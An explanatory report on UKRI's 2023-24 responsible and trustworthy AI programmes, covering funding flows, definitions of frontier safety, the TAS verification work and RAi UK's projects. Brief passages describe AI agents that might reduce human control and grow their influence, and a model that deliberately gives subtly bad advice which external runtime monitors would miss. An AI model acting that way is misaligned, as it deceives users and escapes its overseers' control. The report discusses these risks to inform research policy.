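# UKRI's responsible and trustworthy AI programmes of 2023 and 2024

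## UKRI, its AI funding and what counts as frontier safety

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the main public funder of research in Britain. In 2023 and 2024 it committed well over £100 million to programmes on responsible, trustworthy or foundational artificial intelligence (AI), most of it for work at universities. In the same two years the British government began to address the dangers of the most capable AI models. It hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to test those models.

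Officials described the research funding and the summit in much the same words, which can give the impression that the money went to the problems the summit discussed. Any count of how much of it did depends on how UKRI spends its money and on what "safety" means.

### How the money reaches a university

Parliament created UKRI through the Higher Education and Research Act 2017 to bring nine funding bodies together. Seven are research councils, each covering its own disciplines. The other two are Research England, which supports English universities as institutions, and Innovate UK, which supports businesses.

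Two of the councils matter most here. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), whose field includes computer science, funded the nine university-led AI hubs of 2024. The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) pays for a programme called Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID). They differ greatly in size. BEIS (2022), the business department that then oversaw UKRI, planned £647 million for EPSRC in 2023–24 and £65 million for AHRC, out of about £8.4 billion for UKRI as a whole. Both council figures are on the low side, because UKRI keeps a good deal of money in common pots, including £670 million that year for fellowships and other "talent" schemes. (From 2026 UKRI plans most of its spending by purpose instead of by council, and UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* warns against comparing the new figures with the old.)

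UKRI funds universities in two ways, as its *Our organisation* explains. Research England pays block grants, which give an institution a stable base, and the research councils pay for particular projects. Project grants funded the university programmes on responsible AI, so in principle anyone can trace what the money was for.

Ministers set the total funding and broad priorities, but they do not pick the projects. Under the Haldane principle, which UKRI's *Our relationship with the government* restates, independent experts judge proposals on their quality and likely impact. The wording of a call for proposals is therefore very important, because a panel can choose only among the bids the call attracts, and the subject, whether policing, farming or the loss of control over AI, is decided before the panel meets.

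In late 2022 EPSRC, AHRC, the Economic and Social Research Council and Innovate UK jointly invited bids for one large grant on "responsible and trustworthy" AI. A consortium led from the University of Southampton won the grant for Responsible AI UK (RAi UK). The money came from EPSRC and the Technology Missions Fund, a £250 million UKRI fund for AI, quantum technologies and engineering biology.

RAi UK then became a funder itself. In November 2023 RAi UK (2023) opened a competition "on behalf of UKRI" for Keystone projects, with up to £10 million for three to five grants. One of the winners was at the University of Glasgow, so its money passed from the Treasury through a government department, UKRI and Southampton before reaching Glasgow. An older UKRI programme, Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS), had a similar arrangement. King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* puts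 the central hub's award at £11.7 million, with £4 million of that set aside for small starter projects.

In 2024 UKRI announced a package of new awards under the title *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*. Of that sum, £10.5 million was for the Keystone projects and had been part of RAi UK's £31 million budget since 2023. Adding the £12 million to the £31 million therefore counts the £10.5 million twice.

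The phrase "80% of full economic cost" also causes confusion. Full economic cost means everything a project costs the university, including salaries, equipment, travel and a share of the cleaning, heating and upkeep of buildings. Applicants state the whole sum and UKRI usually pays 80% of it. If a project costs £1 million, UKRI pays £800,000 and the university has to cover the remaining £200,000. In a small later scheme, RAi UK (2025) let industry partners pay the remainder. Otherwise it comes out of the university's other income. Bridges (2026), in *Policy update*, cites data showing that British universities lost £6.2 billion on research grants in 2023–24.

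Announcements do not always make clear whether a figure is the full cost of a project or the 80% that UKRI pays. The £3.5 million ceiling for a Keystone grant was the 80% figure, so a project at the ceiling would cost £4.375 million in full. RAi UK's headline figure of £31 million appears to be the full cost. A University of Cambridge summary of the original call (2022) gives a total budget of £31.2 million and a single award of up to £25 million at 80%. The grants-listing site fundsforNGOs gives the total as £31.25 million, 80% of which is exactly £25 million. UKRI therefore probably paid closer to £25 million and the universities covered the rest, a difference larger than any single Keystone grant.

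### The order of events

The programmes and the government's policy on advanced AI developed at the same time, so the dates matter when judging what each programme could have covered.

- June 2020: UKRI put £33 million into TAS. The University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) gave driverless cars, drones and robots as examples of the systems it had in mind.
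- Late 2022: AHRC began BRAID, which the University of Edinburgh leads.
- March 2023: the government published a white paper on AI regulation. It proposed no new AI regulator. Existing ones were to apply five principles, such as fairness and accountability, each in its own field.
- May to June 2023: RAi UK's grant started on 1 May. The Technology Secretary, Chloe Smith, made it public on 14 June, in DSIT's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*. DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which by then oversaw UKRI.
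- November 2023: at the AI Safety Summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The government founded AISI the same month.
- 6 February 2024: the government answered the consultation on its white paper, a date that Computer Weekly confirms, and announced the nine AI hubs.

Cambridge listed the call behind RAi UK on 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT was released. The deadline for bids was 23 February 2023, according to fundsforNGOs. The councils fixed the terms of their largest grant on responsible AI almost a year before the summit, so those terms can't be expected to reflect it. That excuse does not apply to the Keystone competition, which opened four weeks after the summit ended.

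The government broke up DSIT in July 2026. UKRI now reports to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and AISI (which became the AI Security Institute in 2025) has moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

### What the words mean

The government's February 2024 response, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), includes two glossary entries that are central here.

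Frontier AI means models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. A model no longer counts as frontier once better ones arrive. In 2024, frontier models were the large "foundation models" behind the best-known chatbots. Developers train foundation models on vast amounts of data, and others then adapt them to many uses.

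Alignment means making sure that an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human values and intentions. A misaligned system pursues something its makers did not want.

The research programmes used the terms "responsible AI", "trustworthy AI" and "assurance", but the glossary has no entry for any of them, so their meanings have to come from the programmes themselves.

Trustworthiness is mostly a property of an AI system. King's College London explained that, in the TAS programme, a trustworthy system works as expected for its purpose, and its makers have designed and tested it to be reliable and to suit its legal, ethical and social setting. Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub* adds that this can be judged through formal assurance and certification, or by the opinion of users, industry and the public. A system could pass every formal test without gaining the trust of the people it affects.

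Responsible AI is a broader and vaguer term than trustworthy AI. It concerns the conduct of the people and organisations that design, deploy and use AI, and covers law, ethics, working conditions and public consultation as well as engineering. Gopal Ramchurn, who heads RAi UK, contrasted the two in The Engineer's *UKRI pledges £50m to develop ‘trustworthy’ AI*, saying that people tend to look at trustworthy AI from a very technical angle, as something to test and validate in well-defined settings. In practice, funders often treat the two terms as one, as the 2022 call did.

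Assurance means producing evidence, through testing, verification or audit, that a system meets stated requirements, whatever those are. An engineer who shows that a delivery robot stops for pedestrians is doing assurance, and so is an auditor who checks a lending algorithm for discrimination.

"Safety" has the least settled meaning of these words. DSIT often uses it for protection against AI-related harms of any kind. RAi UK's Keystone call uses it just as broadly, to include making sure that a system works as intended ethically and legally as well as technically. The call also says that the government had recently drawn attention to longer-term safety issues, while "short to medium term risks remain outstanding". Many researchers hold this view, and it is a fair one. A project could therefore have "AI safety" in its description and have nothing to do with the summit's concerns.

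UKRI's usage has not changed much since. In its first AI strategy, published in February 2026, UKRI lists safety, explainability and bias reduction as topics for technical research under "responsible and trustworthy AI". The foreword mentions alignment as one of several issues to consider, but the six priority areas do not mention it.

### Three classes of risk

The February 2024 document sorts the risks of AI into three classes.

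Societal harms come from the ordinary use of AI by people who mean no harm. One example is bias in an automated system that decides who gets credit or which job applicants are shortlisted. DSIT also counts workplace surveillance, copyright disputes and the market power of large AI firms as societal harms.

Misuse risks come from people who want to do damage. They might use AI to carry out cyberattacks or design weapons, and according to the document, AI could let less skilled attackers do more, and on a larger scale. Misuse also includes election disinformation, fraud and fake immigration papers.

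Autonomy risks come from the AI systems themselves as they act with less supervision. DSIT says some experts worry that future AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks in many steps) could actively reduce human control and increase their own influence. It says the likelihood of this "is debated". An earlier government paper more bluntly called this class of risks "loss of control".

DSIT says it does not mean to rank some risks above others, but its document assigns them to different bodies. Just before the pages on societal harms, it introduces AHRC's new funding for BRAID, which it describes as work to define responsible AI in sectors such as education and policing. For autonomy risks, it points to AISI's testing and possible new duties on developers, and names no UKRI research programme.

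### The test for frontier safety

The three classes are useful, but a narrower test is also needed to decide what counts as frontier safety. Misuse covers forged documents as well as weapons, and a societal harm can begin in a frontier model. DSIT gives the example of a flaw in one general-purpose system that leads to discrimination in both healthcare and recruitment.

A project counts as frontier safety if its stated aim is to understand or reduce severe risks from frontier AI. These risks are dangerous capabilities, serious misuse, misalignment and loss of human control.

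In that wording, "from frontier AI" refers to the source of the danger, not the equipment used in the research. Few university groups can train a frontier model, so a method for detecting deception that researchers develop on a small model counts if they intend it for large ones. "Stated aim" excludes work that would reduce the danger only as a side effect. Better mathematics for machine learning may well help alignment one day, but so might almost any progress in the field, and a test that included all of it would not distinguish safety research from other machine learning research.

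DSIT also worries about highly capable *narrow* models, which are very good at one kind of task. One of its examples of misuse is someone using a drug-discovery model to design harmful compounds. A study of that danger falls just outside the test because the model is not general-purpose, even though the possible harm is as grave as any on the list.

Most cases are easier to classify. A study of bias in software that police use to predict which suspects are likely to reoffend, for example, would fail the frontier safety test, because the software does one job in one kind of institution and the harm is unfair treatment, which DSIT classes as societal. Such work is domain trustworthiness, which means making AI reliable and accountable in a particular setting. It can still be important. Marion Oswald, who leads RAi UK's large project on AI in law enforcement, told UKRI that "a miscarriage of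 justice is only a matter of time".

Suppose a team tests whether a leading general-purpose model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The team might give two groups the same laboratory planning tasks, one with the model and one with only a search engine, and compare how far each gets. This study counts as frontier safety because the model is at the frontier, the capability is dangerous and the possible harm is very severe. A study of how often the same model gets a benefits office's opening hours wrong would not count, even though it tests a frontier model.

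## The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme and what it left behind

The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme was UKRI's £33 million effort, begun in 2020, to make autonomous systems dependable enough for people to use and regulators to approve. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* defines an autonomous system as a technology that can make independent decisions, under varying levels of human control, and can learn and change its behaviour. The definition covers pure software as well as robots, but most of the research concerned drones, vehicles and robots for hospitals or homes. Several people who ran TAS went on to run RAi UK.

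### The hub and its nodes

A hub at the University of Southampton, the University of Nottingham and King's College London coordinated the programme. It also funded small projects, trained researchers and dealt with industry, regulators and the public. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, directed the training, according to the University of Southampton's *Southampton to lead £12 million platform for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020). The research projects around the hub, which UKRI called nodes, each studied one aspect of trustworthiness.

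Sources disagree on whether the programme had six nodes or seven. EPSRC's original call, which the University of Cambridge's *Trustworthy autonomous systems* (2019) summarises, offered up to £20.5 million for seven nodes over 42 months. UKRI then launched only six, leaving out responsibility, which the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh to lead £3.2 million project into the Governance and Regulation* still counts as a seventh node. In February 2021 UKRI opened a separate competition on responsibility, with up to £3 million for up to four grants of £400,000 to £700,000 each (UKRI, 2021).

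So there were six nodes, and smaller projects on responsibility received roughly as much money as one node. This is consistent with the figures, since £11.7 million for the hub, a little over £18 million for the six nodes and up to £3 million for responsibility add up to about £33 million.

The responsibility grants paid for philosophy and law as well as computing. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Edinburgh, received over £559,000 for work on "responsibility gaps" (University of Edinburgh, *Project to build trust in autonomous machines*, 2021). Another award, of £700,000, was for a legal and moral framework to trace who is responsible for what a system does (University of York, *Assuring Responsibility for Trusted Autonomous Systems*, 2021).

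Each node received about £3 million. Cranfield University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Security* lists £3,011,796 for Security, and Edinburgh's figure for Governance and Regulation is slightly higher. RoboStar (2020), a York research team involved in both Resilience and Verifiability, reports £3 million for each. The University of Bristol's *Multidisciplinary Bristol team receives £3m to investigate trustworthiness of future robots* and National Technology News' *Universities get £3m to bring trust to autonomous systems* give the same amount for Functionality and Trust.

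| Node | Lead university | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Bristol | Systems whose functions change over time | £3 million |
| Governance and Regulation | Edinburgh | Liability, and evidence that regulators can use | £3.2 million |
| Resilience | York | Engineering systems to withstand disruption | £3 million |
| Security | Lancaster, with Cranfield | Attacks on systems, their networks and their users | £3.01 million |
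| Trust | Heriot-Watt | How people and robots come to trust each other | £3 million |
| Verifiability | Leicester (its leader later moved to King's College London) | Checking that a system behaves correctly | £3 million |

### What "trustworthy" meant

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022), which grew out of a TAS workshop, distinguishes trustworthiness from trust. Trust is an attitude people have towards a system, and they can gain or lose it. Trustworthiness depends on whether the system's design, engineering and operation lead to good outcomes and limit harmful ones.

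The two can diverge even when a machine is safe. Abeywickrama and colleagues imagine an automated vehicle in a busy market square where people wander across the road. The safest choice is to wait until the way ahead is completely clear, which could take hours, whereas a human driver would creep forward. A vehicle that always waited would endanger nobody, but its passengers would soon give up and get out.

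*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), a literature review, identifies eight qualities of trustworthy systems. They include reliability, robustness and security, but also usability, being ethical and "regulatability".

The Verifiability node added an idea that is closer to the later debate on AI safety. Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023) observe in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* that people mostly care about reliability in ordinary machines, but once a machine makes its own decisions, they also want to know whether it makes them for their benefit. The node calls this "beneficiality", and it concerns why a system acts as well as what it does. The paper's examples are the killer robot of *The Terminator*, which everyone would prefer to be unreliable, and real systems that covertly pollute more than the law allows.

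Beneficiality is close to what the government's 2024 glossary calls alignment. An important difference is that the node had much simpler systems in mind than frontier models.

### Specifying and verifying a system that changes

Proof, simulation, testing and monitoring all check a system's behaviour against a specification, a detailed statement of what the system should do. Writing one is hard, as Abeywickrama and colleagues show with the Highway Code, the British rules for drivers. Under Rule 163, drivers who have overtaken should move back to the left as soon as they can, but not "cut in". Learners pick up what that means from an instructor, but a computer needs something measurable, such as a minimum gap to the overtaken car, and the right gap varies with speed and weather.

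The next step is to state what the system may assume about its surroundings. Under another rule, drivers should not pull out in a way that makes someone else slow down. Whether a car complies depends partly on the other driver, so the specification also has to cover how other people behave.

Abeywickrama and colleagues give an example of a specification with a missing assumption. An engineer specifies that a warehouse robot must never hit a wall, then uses a synthesiser, a program that builds a controller from a specification. The synthesiser finds that no such controller exists, because the specification doesn't rule out moving walls, which could hit the robot whatever it did. Once the engineer adds the assumption that walls stay still, the synthesiser can produce a controller.

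The result has the form *A → G*, which means that if the assumptions *A* hold, the system keeps the guarantee *G*. The proof gives no assurance when *A* is false. Developers therefore restrict the system to an operational design domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to work, such as motorway driving, so that they can defend their assumptions.

Mousavi and colleagues argue that no single verification technique is enough. A formal proof covers every case that a mathematical model describes, but the model may leave out something important. Simulation can run through many situations with few resources, and physical trials can expose what the model and the simulator both missed. The node tried to combine these kinds of evidence in shared case studies, including a firefighting drone and a robotic arm that helps people to dress. For the dressing robot, the team built the overall specification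 from smaller models of its parts and used a theorem prover (software that checks mathematical proofs) to connect different notations.

A specification can also be wrong in ways that testing does not reveal. In medical imaging, the only requirement is often to match what experts conclude. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite systems for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays that met this requirement with high accuracy, but did so by relying on irrelevant features of the images.

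All of this gets harder when the system keeps changing after it enters service. Engineers conventionally specify, design, build and test a system before it is used. Aviation standards follow that order, and Abeywickrama and colleagues found none that covered the machine-learning systems then under development for drones. If a drone learns from experience how to land in gusty wind, a proof completed before its first flight may no longer apply to the controller it is using.

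They propose continuing the checks while the system runs, which engineers call runtime verification. A separate program, called a monitor, compares the system's behaviour with the specification. It needs no information about how the learned controller reaches its decisions. For the drone, it could track height, speed and distance from people, and trigger a landing if any of them crossed a limit. Certification would also become continuous, instead of ending at approval.

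The specification also has to change when the drone's task or the law changes. Engineers need tools that compare what each version allows, not just its text, because a small edit can permit very different behaviour. Public opinion can also force a revision, even if the system has been safe.

Mousavi and colleagues wanted this work to lead to a "verified autonomy store", something like an app store in which every component passes checks when it is added and again after each update. By the time of their paper, the node had languages for writing properties, a monitoring algorithm and proofs about particular cases such as traffic rules at road junctions, but the store did not yet exist.

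The TAS Functionality Node worked throughout on systems that change. In its farewell message, it lists as a key finding that the ability to adapt "raises significant considerations" for specification, design, verification and regulation. This finding is close to the problem the node began with, though the node also developed new approaches.

### What the public feared on the roads

The Security node, TAS-S (2024), studied both people and machines, using Britain's National Highways as its setting. It combined a systematic review with creative workshops, a panel survey and focus groups of members of the public. It also built a demonstration in which a large language model applied ethical reasoning to basic transport decisions.

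People's sense of threat came mainly from a lack of trust. They doubted that developers had tested the systems enough, or that the systems would cope with surprises such as extreme weather. They also feared hacking, malfunctions and job losses. In related work on individual behaviour, trust in autonomous systems correlated significantly with trust in regulators and manufacturers, and with experience. This might mean good regulation makes people more willing to use the systems, but it could equally mean some people are generally more trusting.

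The node's firm figures are for electronic stability control, an older form of automation that brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid. Estimates of how much it reduced crashes ranged from 38% to 77%, depending on the method. Crashes were already falling before its introduction, and the trends afterwards were weaker. Since estimates for a device with one simple function differ by a factor of about two, any single figure for the safety of a self-driving car deserves considerable suspicion.

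### What passed to Responsible AI UK

The TAS programme's most obvious legacy was its staff, several of whom took roles at Responsible AI UK (RAi UK). Gopal Ramchurn directed the TAS hub and became chief executive of RAi UK, which lists him in both roles. Joel Fischer, the hub's research director, now leads RAi UK's Cornerstone project. Kate Devlin, who works on AI and society at King's College London and had represented the hub abroad, became deputy chair for public engagement, outreach and policy. Elvira Perez Vallejos moved from the hub's work on responsible research to chair RAi UK's "equities" work, which covers inclusion and bias.

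People continued to move from the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme to Responsible AI UK after the latter had started. The *RAi UK Annual Report 2025* (2025) names Bashar Nuseibeh, who co-wrote *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, as Responsible AI UK's chair of research from July 2025. Wendy Hall helped to chair the first meeting of its international council that October.

This continuity had a practical advantage, because RAi UK began with a network of researchers who already knew each other and had spent three years learning to work across disciplines. The drawback was that its direction came from people whose shared experience was of robots, particular sectors and public trust.

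The programme also passed on its methods for "responsible research and innovation", in which researchers ask early on who might be affected by their work, involve those people and change course if necessary. The TAS hub developed tools for doing this, and the Security node put all its researchers through two workshops on the principles. A follow-on project is adapting the approach for education, according to Durham University's *Meet the Team*. UKRI distinguished this way of running projects from research on responsibility, and applicants to the 2021 competition had to show that they would study how to make the *systems* responsible.

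TAS also left RAi UK a way of starting international projects: the "sandpit", an intensive workshop at which strangers form teams and invent projects. In August 2022 Good Systems, a research programme on ethical AI at the University of Texas at Austin, announced a partnership with the TAS hub. Good Systems (2022) describes a plan to hold a sandpit in the Washington area, together with Johns Hopkins University, for about two dozen early-career researchers. According to Urban Information Lab, which sent two researchers, the sandpit lasted four days and was meant to produce 12-month joint projects. The American and British defence ministries offered the three institutions up to $1 million more for research on trust in groups of machines such as drone swarms. RAi UK has since used sandpits in India.

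The hub presented the programme's results in London in March 2024. The TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024) lists 26 exhibits, including a robot to help with triage in emergency departments, a smart wheelchair, drones that look for diseased trees and a jazz quartet with three AI players. None of the descriptions mentions a general-purpose model. ChatGPT had been public for 15 months by then, but the exhibitors' grants predated it. Five of the showcase's six sectors, all but energy and environment, outlasted the grants and reappear in RAi UK's 2025 portfolio.

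The Security node's final report of October 2024 describes what it produced with £3 million, including 62 publications with 219 citations in total. The node contributed to ISO 39003, an international standard on ethics for autonomous vehicles, and produced a spinout company, Mindgard, which works on AI security. One group found a way to infer the intent behind an unknown drone's flight from the physics of its motion. These are respectable results for a university project of that size. The standard and the company may well last longest, since other people now have a reason to maintain them.

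*Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Responsible AI UK and the European Trustworthy AI Association, looks back at TAS together with European programmes, including the French Confiance.ai. It reports wide agreement on principles such as transparency and human oversight, but less success in turning them into everyday engineering. Tools for checking bias or explaining decisions often fall short of what regulated sectors need for certification, and audits cost too much for many small firms. The paper describes moving the methods of hubs like TAS into mainstream industry as still a significant challenge.

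### Do the methods extend to general-purpose models?

The 2025 white paper also discusses large language models. It reports real progress in assessing older kinds of machine learning, thanks to the operational design domain. A general-purpose model has no such domain, because people decide what to do with it after its release. It also lacks a full specification, because nobody can write down the correct response to every request. A rule such as "do not help anyone to cause harm" has the same defect as the rule about cutting in, but over a far larger range of cases.

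If a developer assumes nothing about what users will type, the verifier has to allow for the worst possible input. For a large model, some input probably produces a bad result, so the verifier can't give a useful guarantee. If the developer assumes that users are honest, the proof may succeed, but it no longer applies once a user is dishonest.

Testing is also harder. An engineer who runs a car through 10,000 motorway scenarios can argue that they resemble the journeys it will make, but it is hard to know what share of a chatbot's future use 10,000 questions represent. Responsible AI UK and its partners conclude that complex neural networks need entirely new verification methods. They suggest that the idea of trustworthiness may have to expand to include avoiding deception and behaving consistently over time.

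TAS researchers had a partial reply, although they were not writing about frontier models. Specifications are nearly always incomplete, but Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that engineers can still learn a lot from analysing a partial one, and they describe mathematical models that mark which parts are unfinished. For example, engineers can check that an AI agent never makes a payment without approval, even if they have no complete theory of good conduct. They could enforce that rule with a monitor outside the model, without knowing how the model works. Runtime monitoring looks like the easiest TAS method to transfer to frontier models.

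Mousavi and colleagues had a more ambitious plan, which covered deep learning, the technique behind today's large models, and included chatbots among the systems to verify. They expected developers to begin with one use in a limited setting and add others as the technology matured. For a general-purpose model, this would mean certifying a product built on it instead of the model itself. A triage assistant has a defined purpose, group of users and hospital setting, so engineers can specify it even if the language model inside can do many unrelated tasks. The Security node's transport demonstration was a small experiment with this approach.

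This is a good answer for hospitals and roads. It is much weaker for frontier safety, because developers release general-purpose models for thousands of uses at once instead of starting small. Certifying the triage assistant also doesn't stop someone else from using the same model to plan a cyberattack. Monitors catch only breaches that somebody thought to specify and that are visible from outside. A monitor could block the unapproved payment, but it would probably miss a model that deliberately gave subtly bad advice.

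The gap is widest for beneficiality. The node's work on verifying an agent's decisions relied on programs whose goals and rules are written out, so that a verifier can inspect them. Whatever goals a large neural network has are spread across billions of learned numbers, so a method that works by reading explicit goals cannot be applied to it.

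## Responsible AI UK: its money, themes and projects

RAi UK began in May 2023 with about as much money as the whole TAS programme. It received a single grant and chose most of its subjects itself, whereas each TAS node had its own subject from the start.

In its call for bids, *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, UKRI suggested dividing the money roughly equally between the leadership team and its own research, a flexible fund for research by the consortium, and a flexible fund for competitions and network-building. About two-thirds of the grant therefore had no fixed subject when the panel chose the winner, as UKRI intended. UKRI also wanted the winner to work out early on what "responsible and trustworthy" in the title meant.

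The call listed gaps in current technology, including fairness, privacy, transparency, and systems that are "reliable, robust, safe and secure". A team could have built a frontier safety programme on the last of these. But UKRI also warned that bids had to represent a large cross-section of the AI research it already funded, which favoured its existing grant holders.

### The £35 million and where it went

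UKRI announced a £31 million award to Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) in June 2023, in *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*. It added £4 million in May 2024, bringing the total to the £35 million that RAi UK now quotes. The original call had allowed for up to £5 million extra if the team produced a good plan for the later years.

Of the additional £4 million, £750,000 went to Public Voices in AI and £650,000 to a study of responsible AI and productivity, both "satellite" projects. UKRI said that the addition would also support the Keystone projects, but gave no breakdown of the remaining £2.6 million. UKRI probably pays only about £25 million of the original £31 million, so its total contribution would be about £28 million if the £4 million is also a full cost, or £29 million if UKRI pays all of it.

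The grant runs until 31 March 2028, a month short of five years. A substantial part of it pays for the consortium itself. King's College London, one of the partners, reported that its share was £5 million, about a sixth of the original award.

Sources give different figures for how much RAi UK has passed on to other projects. UKRI put it at £13 million in May 2024. RAi UK's annual report for 2023–24, *Vision to Reality*, gives three others: £14.6 million distributed through funding calls, "over £15m" in the chief executive's foreword, and "over £17 million" in the description of the programme. Adding the two satellites to UKRI's £13 million gives £14.4 million, which may explain most of the difference between £13 million and £14.6 million. The £17 million may include training projects and work by RAi UK's own researchers, but this is a guess. RAi UK (2026) was still quoting "over £17 million"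 in January 2026, after awarding fellowships and another round of grants, so the figure is probably out of date.

The three Keystone projects received £10.5 million, which is 72% of the total if that was £14.6 million and about 62% if it was £17 million. The 18 projects from the first two open calls shared £2.7 million to £4.1 million, depending on whether the £14.6 million includes the satellites. They averaged roughly £150,000 to £230,000 each, enough for a researcher, some travel and a few workshops.

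An executive team runs the programme. In the first year, Tom Rodden of the University of Nottingham chaired it, with Gopal Ramchurn as chief executive and Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge as his deputy. The staff work in five "pillars": research and innovation, skills, public engagement and policy, equities, and "ecosystem coordination", which means linking with other AI programmes. RAi UK also has an Industry Advisory Board, an Ambassadors Council for contacts abroad, and working groups on health, law, public dialogue, and defence, security and the courts.

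### How the town halls set the agenda

RAi UK decided what to fund by asking people. Between June and October 2023 it held open town halls in London, Belfast, Glasgow and Cardiff. About 100 people joined the first. It also held 22 roundtables with academics, companies, charities and government, and condensed the results into three themes:

- Responsible AI-powered organisations and economies: which principles, suited to each sector, would give organisations, customers and society confidence in AI?
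- Addressing harms, maximising benefits: what would make AI work for people and societies while keeping harm to a minimum?
- AI law, governance and regulation in an international context: how can governments promote trust, fairness and accountability for users, and give international business some certainty?

Applicants for the largest grants then had to focus on one theme, as UKRI's *Responsible AI UK keystone projects* specifies.

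The theme on harms and benefits is broad enough to include AI-designed weapons or loss of control, so no rule excluded frontier safety. The town-hall method still worked against it, because people who come to a town hall on responsible AI mostly bring problems from their own work, and so from their own sector. When RAi UK held a further event for its partners in March 2024, it arranged the discussion tables by sector, with tables for creative industries, security and defence, financial services, transport, and health, and one more on equality and inclusion. A danger from a general-purpose model that belongs to no particular sector would have had no obvious table.

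RAi UK also looked for what it called "community consensus". This process keeps concerns raised at every roundtable, but a concern that a few specialists hold strongly is likely to be covered only by a broad word such as "harms", so applicants can ignore that concern. The timing was also unhelpful, since the last town hall took place three weeks before the AI Safety Summit.

There is a good case for consulting people in this way, because the public was paying, and nurses or musicians know things about the use of AI in their work that computer scientists do not. Lara Carmona of Creative UK, an industry body, said she was struck by how willing RAi UK was to change direction. But people mostly raise problems they already have, so consultation is a poor way to find dangers nobody has yet experienced, and most of the risks discussed at the summit were dangers of this kind.

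### The first 23 projects

RAi UK received more than 370 applications in its first year and funded 23 research projects, about one in 16.

| Funding stream | Call | Projects | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact Accelerator | July to September 2023 | 7 | Putting existing research into practice |
| International Partnerships | July to November 2023 | 11 | Joint work with research centres abroad |
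| Keystone | November 2023 to February 2024 | 3 | Large projects on language models, auditing and policing |
| Satellite | Extra UKRI money; projects began in April 2024 | 2 | Public voices, and AI and productivity |

The partnerships call was the least competitive, with 11 of 78 bids (14%) succeeding. The bids came from more than 40 institutions and proposed partners in 45 countries. Altogether the 23 projects involve researchers at 28 British universities and more than 150 partners outside universities.

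The smaller projects vary a lot. One sorts election spending by category for electoral regulators, and another collects music from genres neglected in AI music generation. Five are worth describing in more detail because they relate most closely to safety or had the clearest results.

AI Regulation Assurance in Safety-Critical Systems is the project whose name most suggests AI safety. Jennifer Williams at the University of Southampton led it with partners at George Washington University and the Australian National University. The team did safety engineering much as TAS had, for systems with a known job. It studied technologies from aerospace, shipping and communications. For each one, it set out to describe a scenario, identify the AI components, define safety measures, and estimate the possible harms and how likely they were. It then looked for gaps in engineering and regulation. By the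 first annual report, the team had categorised the gaps in each case study and proposed ways to reduce the risks.

Unlike most projects of its size, AI Equality by Design has a route to legal effect, because it helped draft technical standards for the European Union's AI Act. The Act sets legal requirements but leaves the technical detail to two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Karen Yeung at the University of Birmingham saw a risk that a company could follow the new standards faithfully and still discriminate unlawfully, so her team joined the drafting on behalf of Equinet, a network of European equality bodies. Responsible AI UK reports that the team secured provisions on fundamental rights in draft standards for risk management, quality management, trustworthiness and data governance. The provisions will matter only if they survive into the published standards, but they would then affect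 every company selling high-risk AI systems in Europe.

Disruption Mitigation for Responsible AI (DOMINOS), which the University of York ran with the University of Toronto, continued the TAS work on specification. It deals with social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules for machines. These rules can conflict. For example, a home-care robot might have to call for help after a person falls, but also respect that person's wish to be left alone. The team built software for writing such rules formally, checking them for problems and planning for disruptions, such as a change in the surroundings or a user's mistake. They also published examples, including a home-assistance robot and a system that helps with diagnosis.

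Automated Empathy (AEGIS), led by Andrew McStay at Bangor University, is one of the few small projects on general-purpose AI. It concerns products sold as companions, assistants or "empathic partners" that appear to understand a user's feelings. McStay's team worked with the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and held workshops in Tokyo. The IEEE published a standard on emulated empathy in 2024, and the team expected another on general-purpose AI partners in 2026. The worry is manipulation and the use of intimate data, especially with children. These are real problems with current chatbots, but they aren't severe risks in the sense used for frontier safety.

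Public Voices in AI was by far the largest of the five. Helen Kennedy at the University of Sheffield led it with colleagues from the Alan Turing Institute, which is the national institute for AI and data science, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. The team reviewed more than 300 studies of public attitudes to see whose opinions researchers had collected and whose they had missed. It employed community researchers in Belfast, Southampton and Lambeth, and gave up to £195,000 to four projects run by or with groups such as platform workers and asylum seekers. It also produced a guide and workbook for organisations that want to involve the public in their AI work.

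### What worries AI researchers

Public Voices in AI also surveyed AI researchers to find out whether the public debate represented their opinions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the responses of more than 4,000 researchers, in what the team believes is the largest survey of its kind.

*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that one question, "What worries you most about AI?", drew 3,718 answers from people in over 90 countries. Karanam and her colleagues sorted the answers by hand.

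| Concern | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI (superintelligent or sentient systems) | 2.0% |

Karanam sees this as a corrective to media hype about human extinction. Few researchers did name extinction, and the share was about the same in universities and industry. The result also suggests that the views at RAi UK's town halls were fairly close to those of the field.

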